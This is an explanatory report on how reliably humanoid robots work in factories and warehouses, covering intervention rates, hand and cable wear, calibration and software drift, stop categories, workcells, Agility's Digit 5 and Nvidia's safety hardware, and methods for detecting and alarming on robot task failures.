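| π0.5 | continuous demonstrations and play | 79 | 38 | 95 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5 | separate demonstrations | 33 | 67 | 54 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5 | continuous demonstrations and play | 63 | 46 | 78 seconds |
| Habilis-β | continuous demonstrations and play, sped up | 124 | 26 | 137 seconds |

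In the continuous demonstrations, a person teleoperated the robot through repeated cycles without a reset in between. For the "play" data, people used the robot to handle objects with no set task. Together, the two kinds of data roughly halved the interventions for π0.5 and cut them by about a third for GR00T. It isn't clear how much of the reduction came from the continuous demonstrations alone, and an hour per policy is a small sample. Even the best policy needed help about every two minutes, which is far too often for normal production.

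In a simulated version of the test, training Habilis-β to move faster raised its output from 251 to 573 tasks an hour and its success rate from 77% to 79%. But the mean time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds, because the robot made more attempts per hour and so failed more often.

Neuromeka's two arms did much better. They used programmed movements wherever possible, and learned policies for grasping the motor, inserting the cables and guiding the soldering iron. In 5 hours and 10 minutes of operation, they made 108 motors with three cables each. Of the 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, 2 failed, which is 0.6% per cable, or nearly 2% per motor if the failures were on different motors. Work also stopped three times, once because solder jammed in the feeder and twice because the operator had forgotten to load cables.

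A trial at a Siemens factory in Germany, also with two arms, was less successful. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes the job, which was to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package. The team recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about 10 hours in all, and then had the robot empty bins of 30 bags. The final success rates did not meet the team's expectations. In the two trials without simplifications, the failed attempts included these errors:

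- In 65%, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, where they could keep the package from closing flat.
- In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag.
- In 15%, it did not push the bag fully into the package.
- In 15%, it grasped the bag badly or not at all.

Some attempts included more than one error. The team traced a large proportion of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects.

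The strongest result comes from a Chinese electronics factory, where a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to company figures in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). However, a robot that averaged three errors per shift would still have about a 5% chance of completing a shift without any.

The large gap between Neuromeka's and Tommoro's results is probably due more to the jobs than to the robots' bodies. One system had a fixture that held each motor still, while the other had to pick from a heap and hit a moving target.

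### Worn hands, cables and hot motors

Hands wear out because they grip objects and take many of the knocks. In *人形机器人的寿命短板*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 彭 (2026) quotes a manager at a robot company as saying that some hands supplied by Inspire Robots broke after about 50 lifts of 5-kilogram loads. Inspire replied that its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in load tests and that the case was not representative. Both accounts may be right if the test loads were lighter or steadier than those in the warehouse.

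A development manager at the warehouse-robot company Geek+ told 彭 that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day and that hands from leading suppliers last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. At that rate, a hand lasts one to two months. Geek+ has a reason to stress the problem because it promotes its own three-fingered design. Many factory humanoids work more slowly. At 400 grasps a day, a hand that lasts 300,000 grasps would last about two years, although heavy loads could shorten that considerably.

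Simple two-fingered grippers last much longer than humanlike hands but can't handle as many kinds of goods. Agility chose simple grippers for Digit, and its customers have put load capacity and durability ahead of humanlike dexterity, according to Build Better's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*.

Wear also affects the parts behind the hand. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* names the forearm as the top hardware failure point of the company's Figure 02 robot. The forearm has to move in three ways, and its motors and electronics share a small space where heat is hard to remove. In Figure 02, it also held a small circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, and cables that moved with the wrist. Repeated bending tends to break the fine wires inside a cable, often causing a fault that comes and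 goes with the arm's position. A wrist that bends ten times per cycle bends 4,000 times in a 400-cycle day.

For the next model, Figure 03, the company removed the circuit board and the moving cables. Each wrist motor's controller now connects directly to the main computer, which leaves fewer parts to fail and makes heat easier to manage. Figure describes the hardware failures at BMW as minimal but doesn't say how many there were, so readers can't calculate how often a forearm failed or how much the new design reduces failures.

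Heat can also stop a robot that is otherwise working well. In a simplified version of the *Humanoid Hanoi* task, the robot stacked three boxes in five consecutive trials, but the sixth ended in a reset because a motor overheated. A short acceptance test in a cool building could easily miss this problem.

### Calibration, surroundings and software

Calibration gives the software the position of each camera and the angle that each joint reading corresponds to. A knock, a loose screw or a replacement part can make the calibration wrong. If the shoulder is half a degree off and the hand is 70 centimetres away, the hand misses by about 6 millimetres, which is more than the tolerance for sheet metal at BMW.

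These errors are hard to spot because the robot's own readings may look normal. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots notice and fix their failures, reproduces the problem by adding a fixed offset to every commanded position. The hand then misses when it reaches for the place where the camera shows the object. In another task, the offset turns the wrist too far but doesn't appear in the wrist's reported angle. A policy that continually compares the positions of the hand and the object in its camera images can correct some of these errors, whereas a programmed movement repeats the same miss every time.

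The robot's surroundings may also change, for example when a supplier switches from matt to glossy film or when low winter sun comes through a loading door for an hour each afternoon. An early version of Neuromeka's system failed to detect motors reliably when the lighting changed or the circuit boards reflected light. The Siemens team had installed light panels and fixtures for the bin and box to reduce such variation. New products are a larger change. Xinhua reports that robots from the Chinese company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, but that figure is for one type of fabric and one product category.

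Engineers call it model drift when a learned model performs worse as conditions move away from those in its training data. This can happen even if the network has not changed since the acceptance test.

Software updates change the network and sometimes make it worse. Humanoid makers have published little about updates that went wrong at working sites, but Gu's laboratory results show how this can happen. Gu added random errors to the position data during training to help the Booster T1 cope with imperfect measurements. Instead, the robot's success rate at picking up a box fell from 70% to 25% with errors of about 1 centimetre, and to 20% with errors of about 3 centimetres. Gu also found that retraining only the part of the system that plans hand movements could make the arms follow those plans less accurately, because the new plans required more than the unchanged controller could do.

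### Maintenance and retesting

Technicians deal with wear on humanoids much as they do on other machines. They inspect grippers and cables, replace parts nearing the end of their expected life, and keep spares on site. On Digit, they can also swap the tools at the ends of the arms to suit the task. Spares are important because humanoid parts can be hard to get. Breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs often held up Gu's experiments, and a factory with one robot and no replacement hand would face the same delays.

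When a worn part causes defects, someone has to find the defective products as well as fix the part. When a soldering tip deteriorates at Neuromeka, the recovery procedure is to repair the tip and then correct the affected motors. The company later added a software check for bad soldering, but it caught only 78% of faults in stress tests, so workers still have to inspect the soldering.

A robot needs recalibrating after a collision or a change of parts, and regular checks against a fixed target can reveal a slow shift before the robot starts misplacing parts. Figure built on-site calibration tools so that different robots would perform consistently. Gu would like humanoids to work without repeated calibration.

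After an update, it is sensible to run the old and new software on the same set of objects, including awkward ones, and to install the new version on one robot first. A test of twenty cycles would almost certainly reveal a drop as large as Gu's, but would usually miss a rise in failures from one in 500 cycles to one in 100. Staff therefore need to watch the robot's results closely for some days afterwards and be able to restore the old version.

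The same records help to detect drift. If a robot starts to need more retries or take longer per cycle, something has probably changed, even if every part still reaches its destination. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* calls for monitoring deployed systems for underperforming models, unforeseen conditions and model drift. This advice is about AI in safety functions, but it applies equally to handling. Many misplaced parts would not appear in records based only on the robot's own reports, so supervisors also need inspection results from further down the line.

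### Do robots improve with use?

Robot makers can reply that their machines improve with use because every robot in a fleet can benefit from what happened to the others. Good evidence supports part of this claim. In *Recova*, training on human corrections raised the average success rate from 24% to 78%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth.

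Experience also improves the rest of the system. When the Chinese company AgiBot brought its G2 robot into a tablet factory in December 2025, it expected an easy start, but the fast pace of work exposed dozens of problems with software, hardware, communications and the connection to other equipment, 彭 reports. The company began fixing them, and later sites should benefit. A large fleet also encounters rare problems sooner. At 400 cycles a day, one robot would take about 100 days to encounter an error that happens once in 40,000 cycles, while a fleet of 100 would encounter it about once a day.

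Errors must be noticed before they can be used for training, and misplaced parts often go unnoticed. Training data can also go out of date. Amazon's stowing robot got 7% faster with a learned model that predicts which attempts will succeed, but engineers had to keep collecting new data as the robot's other behaviour changed. Deployed policies usually improve through updates, each of which requires retesting, and a bad update could reach the whole fleet at once.

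Shared learning does even less to reduce wear. A new policy might make a robot grip more gently or avoid straining a weak joint, but it can't repair a cable, and the robot with the most experience also has the most worn hands. Figure applied what it learned about the forearm to Figure 03 and began retiring its Figure 02 robots. In a stable job, shared learning should therefore reduce how often people have to correct the robots' handling, while the need for inspection, spare parts and recalibration will fall mainly as the hardware improves.

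## Stops, barriers and sensors that protect people

A robot that is about to hit someone has to stop within a second or so, whereas an inspector can catch a misplaced part hours later. Factories therefore rely on stop circuits, barriers and sensors to prevent collisions, and engineers have had to adapt these for humanoid robots, which need power to stay upright.

### Three ways to stop

Machine-safety standards sort stops by what happens to the power.

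| Stop category | What happens to the power | Effect on a standing two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | Balance corrections end, so the robot may fall |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has come to rest, then goes off | The robot can take a step, kneel or sit before it loses power |
| 2 | It stays on after the machine has come to rest | The robot stands still and keeps balancing |

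For most machines, a category 0 stop is the safest choice because it needs so little to work. A switch cuts the power, and on a fixed arm the brakes then clamp the joints. On a legged robot, cutting the power can itself cause an accident. If someone does this because Digit is walking towards a colleague, the robot may topple in that direction, and its software cannot control the fall.

A controlled stop (category 1) is slower. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes Digit's version, in which the motors stay powered after someone presses the emergency stop until the robot can stop gently without falling over. Because the robot is still moving during this time, possibly under the software that caused the problem, designers usually set a time limit after which the power goes off regardless. A working robot has sat down by then, but one whose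 balance software has crashed falls over, as it would have in a category 0 stop.

Category 2 suits short pauses, such as when a robot stands and balances while someone walks past, then resumes work. But its motors still have power, and a fault could set them moving, so the standards don't accept category 2 for emergency stops. Designers normally add a separate check that the robot is staying still, which is harder when it is balancing because its joints constantly make small corrections.

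### How Digit's stops developed

Agility Robotics says that up to the third generation of its Digit robot, the only safety device was a remote emergency stop, so somebody had to see the danger and press the button in time.

The company then added a safety controller, a separate computer outside the robot that could stop it automatically but depended on a communication link. Safety engineers normally treat a lost signal on such a link as a command to stop, because a broken cable can't carry a stop signal. That rule works well for a conveyor, but it made Digit fall when the link failed.

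The next version carried its safety controller on board. The controller is a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a rugged industrial computer that runs a fairly simple program and can step in when the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision. The same round of changes added the controlled stop, which Digit also performs if it loses communication, and a control pendant, a handheld unit that lets the customer's staff intervene. Agility also adopted FailSafe over EtherCAT, a protocol for sending emergency-stop signals and other safety data (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The protocol lets safety messages share a network with ordinary motor data and adds checks that detect lost, late or altered messages.

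A broken link should now make Digit come to rest before it loses power. A safety PLC can trigger this controlled stop and cut the power at the end, but the movement in between still depends on working legs and a working balance controller. Agility concluded that these measures were not enough to guarantee the safety of people near the robot, and it kept every deployed Digit inside a workcell.

### The workcell

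A workcell is an area closed off by physical or sensor barriers so that the robot can work there without people. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes barriers about waist high, while the Digit at Schaeffler works behind plexiglass.

A waist-high barrier that keeps people out may not contain a falling robot. The current Digit is about 1.75 metres tall. If a robot of that height topples stiffly towards a barrier 1 metre high, its head will go over the top unless its feet are at least √(1.75² − 1²), or about 1.4 metres, from the barrier. Outstretched arms would need more room. Keeping that margin on both sides of a cell 3 metres wide would leave the robot almost nowhere to walk, so a small cell needs tall panels that can withstand the impact.

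The gate should stay locked until the robot has finished its controlled stop, rather than simply cutting the power when it opens, as on an ordinary robot cell. Otherwise, someone may walk in while the robot is sitting down or falling. Openings for conveyors usually have light curtains, which are rows of beams that trigger a stop when something breaks them. These must let totes through but not people. The restart button should be outside the cell, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is still inside.

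Workcells take up space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (2,800 square metres), but some warehouses are more than ten times that size. The bigger drawback is probably that walls block people's routes and tie each robot to one place, which removes much of the reason for buying a robot that can walk.

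### What a safety function must prove

A safety function is a complete chain from a signal to an action. When someone opens a gate, for example, a switch signals the PLC, which triggers a stop, and the robot comes to rest and the power goes off. Each performance level limits how often such a chain may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that would leave it unable to act when needed. Level d, the usual requirement for industrial robots, sets the limit at one such failure per million hours, compared with three per million for level c and one per ten million for level e. Digit's safety PLC provides functions that meet level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

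A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one robot, but a fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, accumulates 3 million hours annually. At the limit of level d, a given safety function would fail dangerously about three times a year across the fleet. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a self-test or routine check would usually find the fault before a person got in the robot's way.

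Operating experience alone can't prove that a robot meets level d. Even if Digit's safety functions had never failed in the 65,000 hours that Agility reports, the true rate could still be as high as one failure in about 22,000 hours (at 95% confidence). Showing a rate below one failure per million hours would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and any important change to the design would restart the count.

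Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts and the way they fit together. The usual method is to have two independent channels, either of which can stop the machine. Suppose each channel fails dangerously λ times an hour, a self-test every T hours finds any failure, and a share β of failures disables both channels at once. The function as a whole then fails at a rate of roughly

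λ²T + βλ.

With one failure per 100,000 hours in each channel, a daily test and a β of 2%, the first term is about 2 failures per billion hours and the second is 200. The total is one dangerous failure in about 5 million hours, comfortably within level d. Nearly all of this risk comes from faults that the channels share, such as a common power supply or the same mistake in both programs. The maker also has to show how its engineers specified, reviewed and tested the software, because two copies of a faulty program will fail together.

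### Why the learned policy stays outside

Learned policies fit badly into this scheme because their most worrying failures come from unfamiliar images rather than broken parts. A second copy of the network would not protect against these failures, since it would make the same mistakes. Each retraining would also require a new review of the safety case, and the makers want to retrain often.

Designers therefore normally let the policy control the work and add a simpler safety controller that can override it. The safety controller can check a movement against a set limit without working out whether the movement is sensible. For example, if an arm may move at no more than 1 metre per second and the sensors measure 1.5, the safety controller triggers a stop regardless of the policy's commands.

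A monitor like this can enforce limits only on what it can measure. For example, a speed limit doesn't prevent a robot from stepping on someone's foot at a permitted speed. This hardly matters inside a workcell, where barriers keep people away from the robot, but without barriers the safety system has to detect where people are.

Many wheeled robots protect people with safety-rated laser scanners, which sweep a flat beam above the floor and stop the robot when anything enters a set zone. A walking robot sways, so the beam would tilt with it, and a robot that works close to shelves and conveyors can't stop for every nearby object. In the McKinsey interview, Agility's chief executive says the robot must first distinguish a human from a stone pillar. Neural networks are the best tool for that, so humanoids that work without barriers are likely to have a learned model inside the safety function.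 That model only detects people, and the policy that handles the parts can stay outside the safety function.

### Digit 5

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed for cooperative safety, on 15 September 2026 (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). Cooperative safety means that the robot can share a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers or intended contact. It doesn't cover handing parts to people or working elbow to elbow with them.

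Agility's humanoid robot Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kilograms and can carry 22.7 kilograms. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) describes three new safety features. AI software and several types of sensor detect people, visual and sound signals indicate the robot's next movement, and an independent safety controller starts a graded response when someone enters the danger zone.

The robot can go around the person, stop or sit down. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the choice depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). Standing still with the motors on resembles a category 2 stop. Sitting prepares for a category 1 stop, because a seated robot would not fall as far and probably needs no power to stay in place.

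The robot has to detect people early enough to stop before it hits them. Suppose it is walking at 1 metre per second towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that safety engineers usually assume. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect the person and another second to stop, slowing evenly. In those 1.2 seconds the person covers 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.9 metres and the robot covers 0.7 metres, so to avoid a collision, the robot's sensors must be able to pick up the person from at least 2.6 metres away. If the robot has to sit down, and that takes 2 seconds, the distance grows to over 4 metres. The robot would need further space in case it falls.

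*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an Agility promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Corners are difficult because the person may already be closer than the stopping distance when the robot's cameras first detect them. Slower walking near corners or a camera on the wall can fix this, but better software on the robot can't.

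Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls for machines. In *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, Koetsier (2026) describes a pendant that lets a person stop a robot instantly, and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. In a large fleet, the pendant must make it obvious which robot it will stop. Otherwise, a supervisor could lose critical time by stopping the wrong one, or might have to restart dozens of tasks after stopping them all.

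### The Nvidia hardware

Digit 5's detection software runs on Nvidia's IGX Thor computing module. The module is part of Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software that Nvidia adapted from its work on self-driving vehicles and launched in June 2026.

The most important part is what Nvidia calls a safety island, a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections that is physically separate from the main AI processors. If the detection software crashes or its processor fails, the island can still react. Nvidia describes it as "SIL 3 capable". SIL is a parallel scale for safety functions, and SIL 3 has the same hourly limit as performance level e. "Capable" means the part is good enough for a system of that grade, but a robot built around it can still get a lower grade because the sensors, motors and software count too.

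Halos also includes an open-source design for detecting people with cameras fixed around the site:

1. AI software tracks people and vehicles across the cameras and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A monitor looks for conditions that could make the tracking unreliable, such as a blocked camera, a dropped connection or dimmed lights.
3. Another program combines the events from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
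4. The safety island decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard protection.

In an example from Nvidia, an autonomous forklift loading a trailer keeps stopping because its sensors wrongly detect the trailer's walls and cargo as obstacles. When the site cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's own sensors so that it can work at full speed. The system turns the sensors back on as soon as a worker enters the area or a camera becomes unreliable. The German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has inspected this as a safety concept.

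Nvidia's conclusion that safety and productivity no longer conflict is too strong even for the forklift, since anyone the cameras miss has lost a layer of protection. A humanoid would also be harder to make safe this way because it can't simply brake when the signal changes. For Digit, site cameras seem more useful as an extra warning than as a reason to mute the robot's own sensors.

### Who has checked it

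In November 2025, Agility had an earlier Digit inspected in what the company called an "OSHA-recognized" safety test. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, recognises private laboratories but does not approve robots. Pearl reports that the earlier robot apparently passed, but it was meant for use behind barriers, so the result is little evidence about Digit 5.

Agility is using Nvidia's inspection laboratory, which a US body has accredited, to check its new detection system. The laboratory checks whether a customer has correctly integrated the Halos parts and met the safety and cybersecurity requirements. It then issues a certificate that the customer takes to an independent certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions. Independent certification matters because Nvidia has an interest in the success of robots that use its parts, but it had not yet happened when Nvidia described the arrangement.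 CE marking, which Agility needs to sell the robot in the European Union, was also still a target at the September launch, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026).

Customers have not yet supplied much evidence either. Agility plans early access for the first half of 2027 and general sales late that year. An earlier plan, which Le Fil Robotique also summarises, was to place the first robots with customers from December 2026 and validate the safety features in real conditions at those sites. On either timetable, barrier-free work has barely begun, if at all. The 65,000 hours come from earlier versions of Digit. Orders for the new robot, worth more than $300 million, depend on Agility meeting its specifications and delivery dates.

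### Missed people, sitting robots and lost time

The most serious objection to cooperative safety is that the robot may fail to detect someone. Cameras are good at detecting an upright person in an open aisle, but they are likely to do worse with someone crouching behind a cart or carrying a box that hides most of the body. The safety island and its thousands of hardware checks don't help much, since a network can miss a person even when every circuit works. A monitor for unusual conditions catches a dark or blocked image, but it may not raise an alarm when the network misses a person in an ordinary-looking scene.

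A robot that meets ten people an hour and may miss only one in a million hours can miss no more than one person in ten million. Showing that by testing alone would take about 30 million encounters without a miss. A single bad image doesn't count as a miss, because the network gets another chance a fraction of a second later. Repeated images and different kinds of sensor, which tend to fail in different situations, could lower the rate of misses a great deal, but the maker has to show that they do. Agility broadly agrees, and wants standards to require measured performance for safety AI, including known causes of failure.

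Sitting down creates its own hazards. Digit 5 weighs about 150 kilograms with a full load, and its knees, hips and basket move through space where someone's foot or hand might be. A person who sees a robot drop suddenly may jump back into the path of a forklift. Once seated, the robot is a knee-high obstacle that is easy to trip over and hard for a driver to see. These dangers are probably smaller than the danger of a 129-kilogram robot falling from standing, so sitting down still seems a sensible last resort. It works best if the robot starts early, while the person is still several metres away.

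Frequent stops also reduce output. If people come close enough to trigger 20 stops an hour, and each lasts 15 seconds, the robot loses 5 minutes an hour, or about 8% of its time. At 60 stops an hour it loses a quarter. A line worker stationed 2 metres away could keep it from working at all. Going around people or slowing down reduces output less than sitting, which is a good reason to have a graded response. In a busy aisle, a robot behind a barrier may still work better than one that keeps stopping for passers-by. False detections add to the lost time, and managers under pressure to meet targets may be tempted to make detection less sensitive.

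### The lawsuit against Figure

Outsiders can rarely see how a robot maker handles such trade-offs, but a lawsuit makes serious allegations about Figure AI, whose robots worked at BMW. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports his claim that he had warned executives the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

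Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the case, according to a news summary by AllMind AI. Gruendel wants a jury trial and damages. The reports by Bloomberg Law and Ngo appeared three days after the filing, before any court had examined the evidence, so the allegations remain unproven in the sources used here.

The claim about skulls is physically plausible, but it would be true of many industrial robots. The two sides dispute the more important question of whether Figure took reasonable steps to control the danger. Independent certification would give customers better evidence than either side's account.

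### What people still have to do

With a good workcell, the supervisor no longer has to watch for people straying into the robot's path or reach a stop button in time. Reliable detection of people could do the same without walls.

Someone still has to enter the robot's work area when a basket is on the floor or a tote is stuck. That person should request a controlled stop, wait for the robot to settle, cut and lock off its power, and only then approach. But a robot that has jammed halfway through standing up, or is leaning on a conveyor, can't sit down first, and may fall when its power is cut. The site needs a separate procedure for these cases, and perhaps a hoist or a stand to hold the robot. Workers will feel pressure to hurry, as they did in the fixed-arm accidents of the 1980s.

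Staff have to test the emergency stops, clean the camera lenses and check that the warning signals work. If someone moves a rack or adds a doorway, staff also have to check whether the robot can still detect people soon enough. After an emergency stop, a person must find out why it happened before resetting the robot.

Walls with a gate let a site limit access to a few trained people, but without them anyone can walk up to a robot that has stopped in a shared aisle, and many will want to help. Everyone who uses the aisle, including visiting drivers and temporary staff, therefore needs to know to leave the robot alone and call the supervisor.

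## How trouble is noticed and what a person then does

A supervisor should normally learn about a stopped robot from an alarm rather than from a passing worker. The alarm has to come early enough to keep a small fault from growing, but people stop taking it seriously if it goes off too easily. The response can range from tapping a button to lifting the robot off the floor.

### One fault from start to finish

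Suppose a humanoid is moving totes from a cart to a conveyor, and the corner of one tote catches on the conveyor's side rail. Placing a tote normally takes 6 seconds, and the time limit is 10. The robot exceeds the limit, and a light-beam sensor on the conveyor detects no tote passing.

The robot stops pushing and goes into a safe hold, with both feet down and its grip unchanged, because letting go could drop the tote and pushing harder could bend the rail. Holding the load heats its arm motors and balancing drains its battery, so someone has to respond within minutes.

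Meanwhile, the fleet-management software holds back the next cart and sends an alarm. A useful alarm identifies the robot, the step and the failed check, and includes the last few seconds of video. The supervisor can see from this that a corner of the tote has caught, and tells the robot to pull back 5 centimetres and try again. When that fails, a floor attendant requests a controlled stop, locks off the power and frees the tote by hand.

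A careless restart can cause a second fault. After the attendant puts the tote on the conveyor, the software still records it as being in the robot's hands. Unless someone corrects the record, the robot may try to place a tote it isn't holding. The attendant therefore confirms where the tote is, leaves the cell and restarts the robot at the next pick.

The log entry records the failed check, the cause, the remedy and the time lost. If the alarm took 10 seconds, the supervisor's response 20 seconds, the failed retry 30 seconds, the attendant's walk 2 minutes and the repair 1 minute, the robot stood still for 4 minutes, 3 of them before the repair began.

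The ROSA design automates the first part of this sequence. In an example configuration from Jiang and colleagues, a monitoring model checks every two seconds whether the task is ongoing, done or failed, and has two seconds to answer, so a failure may go unnoticed for about four seconds. The robot then returns to its starting position and tries again, up to three times, before stopping and calling a person. It also calls a person if the server misses its deadline several times in a row, because a movement computed from old images may no longer fit the scene. Returning to a starting position suits an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid that tries this while still gripping a wedged tote could pull itself over.

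### Clocks, scales and force sensors

A time limit for each step needs only a clock and works with any control software. It detects trouble slowly, though, because the limit has to be longer than the step normally takes at its slowest, and it misses every failure where the step finishes on time, such as a part placed crooked.

Checks of weight or position compare the result of a step with what it should be. A scale can show that a basket has arrived, a light beam can show that a tote has passed, and the gap between a gripper's fingers can show that it has closed on nothing. These checks don't depend on the learned policy, so they still work when the policy is wrong. But engineers have to install them for each job, and each check measures only one thing. A scale gives the same reading for a straight basket and a crooked one. The timing of a check also matters. Neuromeka's loose cables passed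 their position check while still shaking, and a second check a moment later might have caught them.

Force measurements are especially useful for detecting trouble when a robot has to fit one part into another. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes a system that predicts the contact force during an insertion and calls a person when the measured force differs too much from the prediction. The system is meant to let one expert supervise several robots instead of watching one continuously.

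A robot's joint readings are a poor way to detect silent failures, which are failed attempts that the robot records as successes. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tests whether these failures can be identified among simulated attempts recorded as successes. The joint readings helped, but only through speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors couldn't resolve. Catching silent failures in a factory will therefore usually take a camera or a sensor where the part ends up.

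### Comparing a run with the training data

A different approach is to measure how far the robot's current attempt has strayed from the demonstrations that people gave it. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, do this with a detector called FLOAT. The policy already condenses each set of camera images into a list of numbers. FLOAT matches the lists from the current attempt with those from each demonstration and calculates

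index = minₙ Σᵢⱼ μᵢⱼ·cᵢⱼ.

Here cᵢⱼ is the difference between moment i of demonstration n and moment j of the attempt, and μᵢⱼ is how heavily the two moments are matched. FLOAT finds the matching that makes the total smallest, then keeps the result for the most similar demonstration. Because FLOAT compares whole sequences, a single odd image has little effect on the index, but a steady drift away from every demonstration raises it.

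The alarm threshold is based on successful attempts. If it is set so that 95% of them stay below it, about 5% of successful attempts will cause a false alarm. FLOAT can adjust the threshold during operation when people report a missed failure or a false alarm.

FLOAT's main weakness is that it can raise alarms for attempts that are unusual but successful. In one test, it raised an alarm when the robot took a long time to grasp a mug, even though the robot went on to hang it up. It was also slow to raise alarms for subtle early errors. FLOAT needs demonstrations of a task before it can monitor it, so it can't be used on a new job straight away.

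### Reading the policy itself

A learned policy may contain signs of trouble before anything visible happens. Some policies generate a movement as a series of tokens, each of which stands for a small piece of the movement and comes from a list of candidates with probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p·ln p.

If one of two candidates has a probability of 98%, H is about 0.1. If both have 50%, H is about 0.7, and the choice is close to a guess.

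*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used entropy and three similar measures to decide when a robot arm in a toy kitchen should request help. A small additional network that looked for patterns in these measures across tokens predicted trouble much better than a single average did. The researchers trained one version on an expert's step-by-step judgements of whether the robot needed help. In familiar conditions, about 20% of this version's requests were needless, and it missed about 22% of the steps that needed help. Another version was trained only on whether whole attempts had succeeded, which is much easier to record. It rarely interrupted a good attempt but missed more than 80% of the steps that needed help. A factory would most want reliable warnings in unfamiliar conditions, but performance fell when the researchers moved the objects or introduced new ones.

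Many recent policies don't supply such probabilities. They produce a movement by refining random noise in a series of steps, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) notes that they have no mechanism for expressing confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that confidence figures, where they exist, are often most reliable after the robot has made some progress. A policy can also be confident and wrong, for instance when two parts look almost the same. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls intervention triggered by uncertainty immature.

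Researchers have also tried to detect failures from activity inside the robot's neural network. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports tests of such a monitor on real robots. On a task with a stove, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. On a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six that occurred at the second cup but none of the four at the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. The samples are small, but they suggest that a monitor can consistently miss failures at particular steps, which an overall detection rate would hide.

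### A second model watching the video

A vision-language model can answer a plain question about camera images, such as whether the tote is on the conveyor. It needs no information about how the robot's control policy works, and it can detect when a robot is moving smoothly but making no progress on its task. However, it is slower than a sensor and can't assess anything the camera doesn't show.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a system that combines such a model with a faster detector. The fast detector checks for erratic behaviour by measuring how much the policy's planned movements change from one moment to the next, while the vision-language model checks for stalled progress. An alarm from either one interrupts the work, so if each wrongly flags 2% of good cycles and their mistakes are independent, about 4% of good cycles are interrupted.

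### Why most alarms may be false

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector wrongly flags only 2% of good cycles. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 cycles and fails in 10 of them, and its detector catches 90% of failures. The detector catches 9 failures, misses 1, and wrongly flags about 20 of the 990 good cycles. The supervisor gets about 29 alarms, and more than two thirds of them are false.

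In general, if a share p of cycles fail, and the detector catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good cycles, the share of alarms that are real is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

The share of alarms that are real falls as the robot gets better. If the robot fails once in 1,000 cycles, the same detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every real one. A supervisor who has dismissed 20 in a row may well dismiss the next without looking.

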